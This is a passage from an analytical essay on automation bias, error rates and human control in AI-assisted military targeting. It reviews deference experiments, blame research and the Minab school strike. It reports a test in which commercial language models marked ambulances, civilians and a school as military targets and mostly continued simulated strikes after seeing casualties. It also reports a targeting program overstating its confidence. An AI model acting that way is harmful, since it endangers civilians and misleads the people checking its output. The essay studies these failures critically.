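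The wording of a proposal may also affect how closely people check it. In a target-identification experiment, *Teammates Instead of Tools* compared a software agent that reported what it thought a target was with one that marked the target and asked for consent. Participants distrusted the first agent more. The study suggests that the word "thinks" may have prompted them to ask why, while they accepted a mark without question. This explanation was offered after the results were known, and the agent's role changed along with its wording. If the explanation is right, a screen that reads "possible barracks" would get more scrutiny than one that shows a target already marked.

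*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* warns that human error is highly likely in tasks like watching a weapon until impact with the power to abort. The operator has to stay alert through many uneventful flights and then notice the one that is going wrong. Requiring this monitoring can therefore fail, although it looks like a stronger safeguard than a single approval.

### The moral buffer

Cummings also thinks the interface can weaken an operator's sense of responsibility. She calls this a moral buffer, meaning a psychological distance between people and the harm they do. A screen hides the victims, and a computer's recommendation makes it easier to feel that the machine decided.

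Cummings bases this argument on other people's research rather than an experiment on missile crews. She cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who reports that soldiers often refuse to kill at close quarters but hardly ever at long range. She also cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. About 70 per cent refused to go on when the victim was beside them, compared with 35 per cent when the victim was in another room.

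Unlike Milgram's participants, who knew that they were hurting someone, an officer who mistakes a school for a barracks does not know that children are inside. Distance from the victims therefore cannot explain the mistake alone, but it could explain why the officer didn't bother to open the target folder.

There is better evidence that accountability affects how carefully people check. Cummings describes a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people in a flight simulation made fewer errors of both omission and commission, and performed better overall, if they had to justify their strategies and results. If the same is true of targeting staff, an accountability gap is also a cause of wrong strikes, because people who never expect to explain a decision have less reason to check it.

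Cummings recommends involving as few people as possible in each decision, since individuals tend to make less effort in a group. She suspects that people can come to treat the computer as another member of the group and pass some of the responsibility to it. Her advice conflicts with the usual response to a wrong strike, which is to add a reviewer, although a reviewer who looks at new evidence would still be useful.

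### Advice about aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military identification task. The participants were 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they did ten more under time pressure, with part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and was either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

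Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Their response to the AI varied with their knowledge and experience of such technology. Those with the least switched about 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate amount 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to overestimate it.

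Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, however, because the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing does no worse by taking advice that is right half the time. The curve is therefore clearer evidence of who follows AI advice than of who makes mistakes because of it. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers on AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

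### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much stronger deference to a machine. They tested 135 people from a university and then 423 online, none of them recruited as soldiers. Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

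The robot disagreed with participants at random half the time. When it did, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. In the first experiment, their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before the robot spoke to 53.8 per cent after it disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65 to 41.3 per cent. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference to these decisions, and a humanlike appearance and manner increased deference only slightly. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

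Deferring to the robot would have been sensible if it had been good at the task. Let p be the chance that a person is right and q the chance that the adviser is right, and suppose that they make their mistakes independently. If they disagree, the chance that the person is right is

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

If the person is right 65 per cent of the time and the robot 80 per cent, the person's answer has about a 32 per cent chance of being right when the robot disagrees, so the person should switch. If the robot is right only 50 per cent of the time, that chance is 65 per cent, and the person should not switch. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves, although it had told them it was fallible and they never learned whether its answers were right. Their mistake was to assume, without evidence, that the robot was competent.

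The participants also had nothing left to check, because the symbol had disappeared. An air-defence crew with only a label on a screen is in a similar position. The case of the school in Minab differed, because recent images existed and staff had time to find them. Horowitz and Kahn's easier rounds are closer to that case, because all the features needed to identify the aircraft were at least partly visible.

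### What cadets did

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same aircraft test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. It measures automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9 per cent. Among the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

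Military training may explain the difference in automation bias between the cadets and the public, but the experiment did not test this. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they already knew more about AI and had scored higher in practice (77 per cent, against 52 per cent for the public). The difference in bias remained after adjustment for AI knowledge and practice scores, but the adjustment could not remove every difference between the groups. The public had also taken the test in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made AI mistakes familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task had not changed, but the participants' attitudes to AI may have changed.

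Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing as when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was human or artificial made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' greater trust in tested advisers as well placed, and it would be if such descriptions were reliable. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a manufacturer that exaggerated its testing might mislead cadets more than it would mislead people who ignore such claims.

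The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of these rounds. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The cadets did five easier rounds each, and AI advice appeared in about four rounds out of nine, so roughly 520 easier rounds would have included advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Keeping a correct answer that the AI had confirmed would then count as rejecting its advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it.

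Ignoring a machine that is right can be dangerous. The crew of the *Vincennes* failed to use Aegis properly when they disregarded its accurate data on the airliner's climb. But they did not overrule a correct identification, because Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft. Kahn and colleagues cite the case but write incorrectly that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with either a talking robot or a human adviser. The adviser helped with tasks such as validating targets. Each cadet then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a war. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Of the cadets with a robot, 48.8 per cent changed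 their answer, compared with 47.6 per cent of those with a human.

The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had shifted their answers the first time shifted them again. This suggests that their answers were easy to change, but some cadets might have changed their minds because the question was repeated. A third group that received no advice would have shown how many. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between human and robot advisers. The dilemma had no factually correct answer, so the study measured influence over values and cannot show whether three months with a robot would make cadets better at noticing a misidentified target.

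These results are compatible with Holbrook and colleagues' findings, because the West Point cadets could usually check the AI's advice against the picture, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory. Future officers may be good at using evidence in front of them and still defer to a machine when they have none.

### Whom people blame

Most research on blame uses vignettes, short invented cases in which participants judge what each character did. The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues used one in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), where a repairman or a robot could save four miners by diverting their train towards a single worker. According to Tossell and colleagues' summary of this line of research, people generally blame humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction. The difference shrinks when the robot seems more human.

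In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz asked people to judge a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone that had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound where a child was at risk. Over 80 per cent of the respondents they analysed thought the missile should be launched, whoever was deciding. But respondents blamed people and machines differently. Malle and colleagues think this is because respondents saw the pilot as part of a military structure that could justify the decision, and were less ready to accept that justification for a machine.

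Many people in these studies were willing to judge a machine morally. Sparrow argues that a machine cannot deserve blame, and he could still be right, since people can blame something that doesn't deserve it. But blaming the machine could matter in practice if it made people less interested in who had bought it, tested it or sent it to war.

The decision-makers in Malle's cases also knew whom they might kill, whereas the central problem in a mistaken strike is that they don't. James Igoe Walsh's survey experiment, *Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (2015), is more relevant to such mistakes. He asked Americans about missions that went wrong, including some that killed civilians. When the weapon was autonomous, they still held political and military leaders responsible, but they also blamed its designers and programmers. Some philosophers, by contrast, think nobody is to blame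 in such cases.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, tested how far concerns about accidents, responsibility and human dignity changed Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons. Support depended strongly on whether people believed that these weapons made more errors than weapons under human control. But a person who supports a weapon because it is accurate can still want someone punished when it kills the wrong people.

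The choice between consent and veto may affect blame as well as safety. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. If the same is true in war, people would blame an officer less for failing to veto an attack on a school than for approving it. A veto system would then let through more unchecked targets and also reduce the blame on the officer supervising it. A force that wanted to protect its officers from criticism would therefore have a reason to prefer the more dangerous system.

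Officers' views matter more than the public's in most cases, because officers usually conduct the inquiry. The cadets surveyed by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in 2024 were open to military AI in principle but cautious about its use and oversight. Their answers concern trust and are a poor guide to whom they would punish. The military's decisions after real strikes, such as those in Kunduz and Kabul, are better evidence.

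### What a simulation can show

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody's life or career depended on the answers. Real stakes might make people check more carefully, or rely more on advice they can later use as an excuse, so the exact percentages should not be applied to a command centre. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable, since everyone in it faced the same artificial conditions.

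The experiments may also make human checking look better than it is. Participants in the aircraft and robot studies had to give their own answer before hearing the machine's, but an officer using Maven may see the software's proposal first and never form an independent view. Wrong advice was common in the experiments, whereas a system good enough for an army to buy should be wrong much less often. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy.

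Suppose one machine is wrong about 100 of 1,000 targets and its reviewers catch half of the mistakes, leaving 50. A better machine is wrong about only 10, but its reviewers have learned to trust it and catch just one, leaving nine. The better machine is still much safer, but it would be hard to justify holding its reviewers responsible for the remaining nine mistakes if the force had given them no realistic way to stay alert.

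Few real cases can be compared with these experiments. Marijan's 2026 opinion article *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes an investigation by The Independent and Airwars into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. He is the first publicly known victim of an air strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. To measure automation bias in such operations, researchers would need records of the proposals officers accepted and rejected, including those that turned out to be harmless.

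### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Requiring people to justify their decisions is among the best-supported measures because Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it directly, although in a flight simulator. A targeting cell could do this by asking the approving officer to write down which image shows that the building is still a barracks. The rule would achieve little if the officer merely copied the software's explanation.

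The evidence for giving people more time is weaker than one might expect. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. But difficulty depended on how much of the aircraft was hidden as well as on whether people had seven or ten seconds, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. A few more seconds also would not help someone whose only evidence is the machine's label. Time is more useful when there is something to look up, as there was before the strike on Minab.

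Training is promising because of the West Point results, but a proper test would randomly assign similar officers to different courses and then give them wrong advice. Cummings notes that earlier studies of training against automation bias had conflicting results. Reducing the bias might also make people distrust good advice, so researchers would have to measure both how often officers accept wrong advice and how often they reject good advice.

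Telling the cadets how well tested a system was did influence them. But this conveys uncertainty only crudely, because the description applied to the adviser in general and not to a particular aircraft. A useful warning on a target list would be specific, such as a note that the latest image of a building is nine years old. The aircraft experiments do not show whether officers short of time would act on such a warning, but the reported warnings before Minab suggest that some might not.

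Holbrook and colleagues propose making people think for a set period before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. In an experiment they cite, such measures reduced excessive trust, but the task was planning healthy meals. Their own participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed, so an independent first judgement is not enough if people have no confidence in it.

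Marijan wants commanders and operators to have the authority, time and training to question AI recommendations. The aircraft and robot experiments cannot test the effect of authority because participants worked alone and nobody punished them for refusing. In a real headquarters, a junior officer may doubt a target and approve it anyway because a superior wants the list finished. Kahn and colleagues accept that an armed force could also order its staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies. They suggest studying such procedures in laboratory experiments with whole teams.

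## Tests of target-recognition systems, and what error rates mean at scale

In most experiments on automation bias, the researchers set how often the machine gives wrong advice. Armed forces rarely publish how often the systems they use are wrong. The few public figures come from very different tests. Even a correct figure can mislead, because software that classifies 95 per cent of buildings correctly can still produce a list of targets that is mostly wrong.

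### Where the 60 per cent comes from

According to a March 2026 Military Times article on the Minab strike, Maven was about 60 per cent accurate and human analysts were 84 per cent accurate in Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The article also reports that Maven's accuracy falls below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. It gives no matching figure for analysts, who also see less in fog, so people and software can be compared only on their overall averages.

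The data was about two years old when the war with Iran began, and Maven may have improved since. Military Times does not say what kind of object the test used or how many images it included. "Accuracy" could mean the share of real tanks that the software finds, the share of its marks that really are tanks, or the share of all images that it labels correctly. Missed tanks leave the enemy with more tanks. The second measure is the most informative about the risk to civilians, because if only 60 per cent of marks are right, four in ten are on something else, perhaps a tractor. Israeli officers measured the equivalent share for Lavender when they checked a sample of its names and judged about 90 per cent to be correct.

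Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He was describing missed targets, and the Pentagon's figures, which the article treats as confirmation, may count a different kind of error. He also said that automatic targeting works in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. Iran's fixed bases may fit that description, but so does a school next to a base, and seeing a building clearly is not enough to know what people use it for.

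A program's confidence score cannot replace a test. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, blamed the training data. In the legal example, the officer relied on a program's 90 per cent confidence that the school was a barracks. If that program were as overconfident as the Air Force's, about 75 of every 100 proposals with that score would be wrong, rather than the ten that the score implies.

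Software also performed poorly against camouflage in a simulation that the AI company Anthropic ran for *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Language models wrote software to guide a simulated drone to a vehicle already marked as its target. Claude Opus 5 did best. Its software hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80 per cent of launches but a low-contrast one on only 8 per cent. Across all nine settings, it hit the target on 20 per cent of 540 launches. No model consistently solved the settings with camouflage, evasion or decoys. Anthropic accepts that nothing substitutes for testing real hardware. The software also did not have to judge whether the vehicle was a lawful target, so these results are only weak evidence about misidentification.

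In another of Anthropic's tests, models had to work out where 6,000 social-media photographs were taken. The best model's median error was 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for top players of GeoGuessr, an online game with a similar task but different images. Anthropic called this "approaching superhuman". Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, tested the claim for the investigative group Bellingcat and found big improvements, but concluded that people remain essential. Beating people may not be good enough for targeting, because an error of 37 kilometres is far too large for choosing a building to attack.

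### The school in the satellite photographs

In November 2026 Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published a test that used photographs of the school in Minab. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, examines whether commercial models will help with targeting at all. The company tested 14 models from eight developers in three settings.

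For the first setting, Jaff and Ozerov built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists and ambulances, and took images from almost 200 drone viewpoints. The models had to mark military targets. The table gives the share of responses that marked at least one target when the request was plain, as reported by NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* and Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*.

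| Model | Developer | Responses with at least one target |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 78% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 36% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 6% |

These figures measure willingness to mark targets, so a response that marked only a tank counts the same as one that marked only an ambulance. Some of the marks were clearly wrong. In frames that Vals released, Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and 14 civilians in a single scene, according to NDTV. Albeu reports that some models also failed to treat surrendering soldiers and journalists in press vests as protected. An error rate for ambulances would be the number a model marked divided by the number it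 was shown.

The second setting also measured whether models were willing to assist with strikes. Models reported whether people were visible in drone images, and each positive report led to a simulated strike. Most models continued after seeing images of the casualties. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused after several steps, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026).

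The satellite test comes closest to measuring misidentification. Vals used public photographs of Minab from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separates the school from the military compound. One shows children in a playground. The models had to identify military targets with coordinates or boxes, and some requests limited them to three targets. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* explains that Vals counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline.

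Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials with plain requests (69 per cent), according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*. That was double the rate of any other company's model, and OpenAI's three models never marked the school. With so few trials, Opus 5.5's true rate on these photographs could plausibly be from about 50 to 80 per cent. All the trials used the same site, so they do not measure how often the model would mistake other schools for military targets.

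CNews reports that OpenAI's models mostly returned empty lists or refused, so their result is not good evidence that they recognised the school. Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92 per cent of satellite responses, compared with 6 per cent for Opus 4.5, released a year earlier. If the 92 and 69 per cent figures come from the same trials, Opus 5.5 included the school in about three-quarters of the responses in which it marked anything.

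Vals links the change between the two Claude models to the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should behave. Jaff and Ozerov say this constitution lacks the earlier version's emphasis on peacefulness. That change may have made Claude more willing to mark targets, but the models probably differ in many other ways too, and the constitution would not explain why a model that is willing to mark targets picks a school.

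The satellite result weakens Albergotti's argument that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab. Opus 5.5 usually marked the building even though it had recent images. It might have done better with an internet search, or if asked whether a building on the target list had changed its use, which is a different task from marking military targets. The test therefore doesn't settle whether software could usefully check old records, but it is a reason to try such software on known schools before relying on it.

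The test does not show that Claude contributed to the real strike, which happened seven months before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played, but that the use did not violate the company's policies because a person makes the final decision.

Vals informed several of the companies on 1 November and waited two weeks before publishing. Anthropic's spokesperson, Eduardo Maia Silva, called the results unacceptable and said the examples were "very clearly against our rules". He said the company had banned users for such behaviour, would continue to do so and was already developing further safeguards. He added that current AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the company also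 said the test concerned Claude's image recognition, not a real military operation.

This reply deals mainly with customers who break the rules and says less about permitted military uses in which Claude helps choose targets and a person approves them. If the model is too unreliable to act alone, the safety of those uses depends on whether that person notices its mistakes.

Vals acknowledges that it did not evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in real US military workflows. It used commercial models, and military versions may behave differently. According to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*, Vals also thinks such models are too slow, and drones' computers too limited, to guide weapons easily in real time. It thinks a more immediate risk is that people will use the models to label large amounts of combat footage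 to train other targeting software. A model's mistake about ambulances could then affect a weapon long afterward, and investigators might find it hard to trace.

### Why an average hides the schools

Schools are rare in most test sets. Suppose one contains 10,000 buildings, 50 of them schools. A program could mistake every school for a barracks and still classify 99.5 per cent of the buildings correctly. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure, and a commander who read it would not know that the program had misidentified every school.

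Testing the schools separately requires many schools. If a program makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level). To show that it mistakes fewer than one school in 1,000 for a military building, testers would have to run it on about 3,000 different schools without an error. Showing the program 32 photographs of one school 100 times each would not be enough, because those trials would not be independent.

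Protected emblems can also be hard to detect. A red cross on an ambulance may fill only a few pixels in an image taken from high above, and paint that is obvious in daylight may not show up in infrared. A program that tells lorries from tanks in clear colour images could therefore perform well on average and still miss every emblem at night. A test that includes no ambulances doesn't measure how well the program recognises them.

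Sites whose use has changed are harder still, because the test's answer key may be wrong. Testers may take it from the same database that the military uses for targeting. If that database lists the school in Minab as a barracks, the test will penalize a program for correctly identifying a school and reward it for repeating the error. Only a fresh check of the sites would reveal this. The building may also have kept the shape of a barracks, in which case its new use shows in small details such as a painted sports field or a new public entrance.

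### An illustration: 10,000 buildings

Suppose software scans a district with 10,000 buildings, of which 200 are military. It flags 90 per cent of the military buildings and 5 per cent of the others. These numbers are invented, since no military has published both rates for a system used in war.

The software correctly flags 180 of the 200 military buildings and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 civilian ones, so 73 per cent of its 670 flags are wrong. It still classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 buildings correctly, an accuracy of about 95 per cent. Software that flagged nothing would be 98 per cent accurate, because 9,800 of the buildings are civilian.

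Civilian buildings dominate this district as friendly aircraft dominated the sky over Iraq in 2003, so even a small error rate makes most flags wrong. If b is the share of buildings that are military, s the share of military buildings that the software flags, and f the share of civilian buildings that it flags, the wrong share of all flags is

(1 − b)f / [(1 − b)f + bs].

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on where a force uses the software. In an area with 200 military and 200 civilian buildings, the same program would produce 180 correct flags and only ten wrong ones, so about 5 per cent of its flags would be wrong. A manufacturer that tests its software on a military range could therefore honestly report few false alarms, and the software could still do badly in a city.

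Now suppose people review the 670 flags from the first district, and assume in their favor that they never reject a military building.

| Share of wrong flags that reviewers reject | Wrong flags that remain | All flags that remain | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | 670 | 73% |
| 30% | 343 | 523 | 66% |
| 80% | 98 | 278 | 35% |

If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrong flags, more than a third of the buildings left on the list are still civilian. Reviewers would have to catch about 96 per cent to reduce the wrong flags to 20, or 10 per cent of the list. Engineers could achieve the same result without reviewers by cutting the software's false-positive rate from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

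A real force would not attack every flagged building. It would normally combine the flags with intercepted communications, informants' reports and older records, which could remove many of the errors. But these sources help only if they are independent. The sources at Minab were not, so adding reviewers could not have had the effect the table suggests.

Errors can also build up when one program relies on another. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who studies the safety of AI systems, told Democracy Now! that programs with low accuracy feed into one another at successive steps of a strike. Suppose one program recognises vehicles correctly 80 per cent of the time, and a second, given a correct input, identifies their unit correctly 80 per cent of the time. Both will be right only 64 per cent of the time. Someone who sees only the second program's answer may not realise that it depends on the first.

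### Twenty people and 1,000 targets

A 2024 case study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven in exercises with the roughly 2,000 who had worked on targeting during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison is the source of the claim, sometimes made by supporters of AI-assisted targeting, that 20 people can now do the work of 2,000. The claim concerns how efficiently a cell can process targets and does not establish that 20 people can verify them as well as 2,000 did.

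Suppose 20 reviewers have to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about the number that US forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran. If they all worked without rest, they would have just under 29 minutes for each target. If each worked an eight-hour shift, they would have less than ten. Two thousand people working round the clock would have 48 hours of staff time per target.

Some of those 48 hours would have gone on copying data between systems, preparing slides and passing on messages, which make up much of the work in a large headquarters. Software can take over those tasks without making a strike less safe. Strikes become less safe if the force also cuts the people who would have requested a new image or noticed that two records disagreed. Judging the claim requires knowing which tasks the other 1,980 people did and what happened to each task.

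If a commander demands a fixed number of targets, the time available for each flag falls further as reviewers catch more mistakes, which makes careful review harder. In the illustration, reviewers who reject 80 per cent of the wrong flags approve 278 out of 670. To approve 1,000 targets at that rate, they would have to examine about 2,400 flags, with 12 minutes for each. Reviewers who reject only 30 per cent of the wrong flags would have to examine about 1,300, with more than 22 minutes for each.

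Twenty-nine minutes may be enough time to check a tank in open ground that a drone is still watching, but it is probably too short for a building whose use can be confirmed only by asking another agency for a recent image. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

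### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests examine a model alone. In *Testing the Limits*, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, argue that tests should cover the whole system in which a force uses the model, including the data, screens, operators, chain of command and pace of work. They say that AI companies mostly compare their models under fixed conditions and set most of their own safety standards, and that these standards do not cover the law of war or military decision-support.

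Evaluators could test the whole targeting process by giving an ordinary team a list with known errors, such as ten schools with outdated records, and counting how many of the errors reach the commander for approval. The team would have to work at its wartime pace without knowing which entries were false. This would measure the software's and the reviewers' errors together, which neither the Vals test nor an experiment on automation bias can do.

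The Pentagon has published one result from an Army exercise, but it concerns speed. According to the Pentagon, new tools, including a layer of civilian information for Maven, reduced the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the claim, and that saving time is different from being accurate. The tools might still protect civilians if staff used the time saved to examine doubtful cases, but they might not if commanders used it to add more targets.

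Language models may also fail in ways that tests of older software would not detect. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a report from the policy research institute IAPS, warns that such failures could lead a force to mistake civilian objects for military ones or to underestimate the expected harm to civilians. It bases this warning on failures that researchers have observed in experiments, which don't show how common they are in a headquarters. AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* argues more broadly that there is no evidence that military AI meets even basic principles of safety engineering. This is hard to assess because a military could have good test results and keep them classified.

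Unpublished or missing error rates make it harder to hold anyone to account for a wrong strike. Simpson and Müller's tolerance level can settle who is to blame only if somebody has set one, such as a maximum error rate for schools. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Centcom, told a conference in March 2026 that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer. But a commander who was never told the error rate could answer a charge of recklessness by saying the risk was unknown, and the officials who never ordered the test may be harder to identify.

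## Proposals for meaningful human control, applied to missile strikes

A commander can approve every strike on a list without knowing how often the software that produced it is wrong. Campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have therefore tried to specify what a person must know and be able to do before approval counts as control. Most of them call this standard "meaningful human control".

The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. A minister had just told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But the Ministry of Defence had said in a 2011 doctrine note that an unmanned aircraft firing based on its own sensor data could be "entirely legal", provided its software properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36 pointed out that people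 always set some parameters of a machine's mission, so the minister's promise ruled out very little until the government said what kind of control it meant. Within two years, according to Article 36, the UN's investigator on unlawful killings and its disarmament research institute had both taken up the idea.

### The main versions

Article 36's original version sets three requirements for each individual attack:

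- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reasons for proposing each target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects.
- Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

Article 36 (2016) wrote in a background paper on the key elements of control that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people should be able to intervene in time. It also said accountability should extend to those who produce the weapon and those who supply the information.

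Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre started from the ways armed forces already use weapons. Their *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) has three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, "given what they know about the target, the weapon, and the context".
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon for effective control, and the force has trained its operators properly.

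The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a list of limits on autonomous weapons in 2021, and ICRC (2026) repeats them. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It would restrict the rest by:

- type of target, allowing only objects that are military by nature, such as warships;
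- duration, area and scale of use;
- situation, allowing use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- human supervision, with the ability to intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The system includes the weapon and the people, screens and databases involved. They adapt a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, under which the system would report children if they were at the target and would not if there were none. A correct answer in one case is not enough. They describe software that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies but was only detecting snow in the background,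 so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracing, the second condition, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to know that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to avoid a crash, but responsibility for it traces back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the person identified by tracing to be able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just available to blame for it.

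### Three strikes

The table applies these versions to three strikes. In the first, a cruise missile flies to coordinates from an outdated list and destroys a school that used to be a barracks. In the second, a frigate fires at an enemy corvette, but the missile's seeker follows a fishing boat. In the third, an air-defence crew has about a minute to decide whether to fire at a friendly jet that its screen labels as a missile.

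| Version | Outdated coordinates | Missile searching for a ship | Air defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Fails on accurate information | Passes in empty water with a recent position; otherwise doubtful | Fails if the crew know little beyond the label |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Commander probably passes, unless staff ignored warnings | Passes if the crew know the seeker's limits | Passes if the crew have proper training |
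| ICRC | Does not apply | Fails near civilian vessels, or if nobody can stop the missile | Does not apply if a person approves each launch |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails tracking, and probably tracing | Fails tracking near civilian vessels; may pass tracing | Fails tracking; tracing doubtful |

The versions of meaningful human control differ most on a strike based on an outdated target list. Article 36's 2013 wording requires "adequate" information, and a lawyer could argue that a full target folder is adequate even if its contents are wrong. The 2016 paper requires accurate information and warns that accuracy declines with time, so the strike fails its standard. Horowitz and Scharre let a commander rely on other people's choice of target and hold those people responsible for that choice, as long as the commander doesn't trust them blindly. This is realistic, but if everyone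 reasonably relies on someone else, a false record can pass through the whole chain uncorrected.

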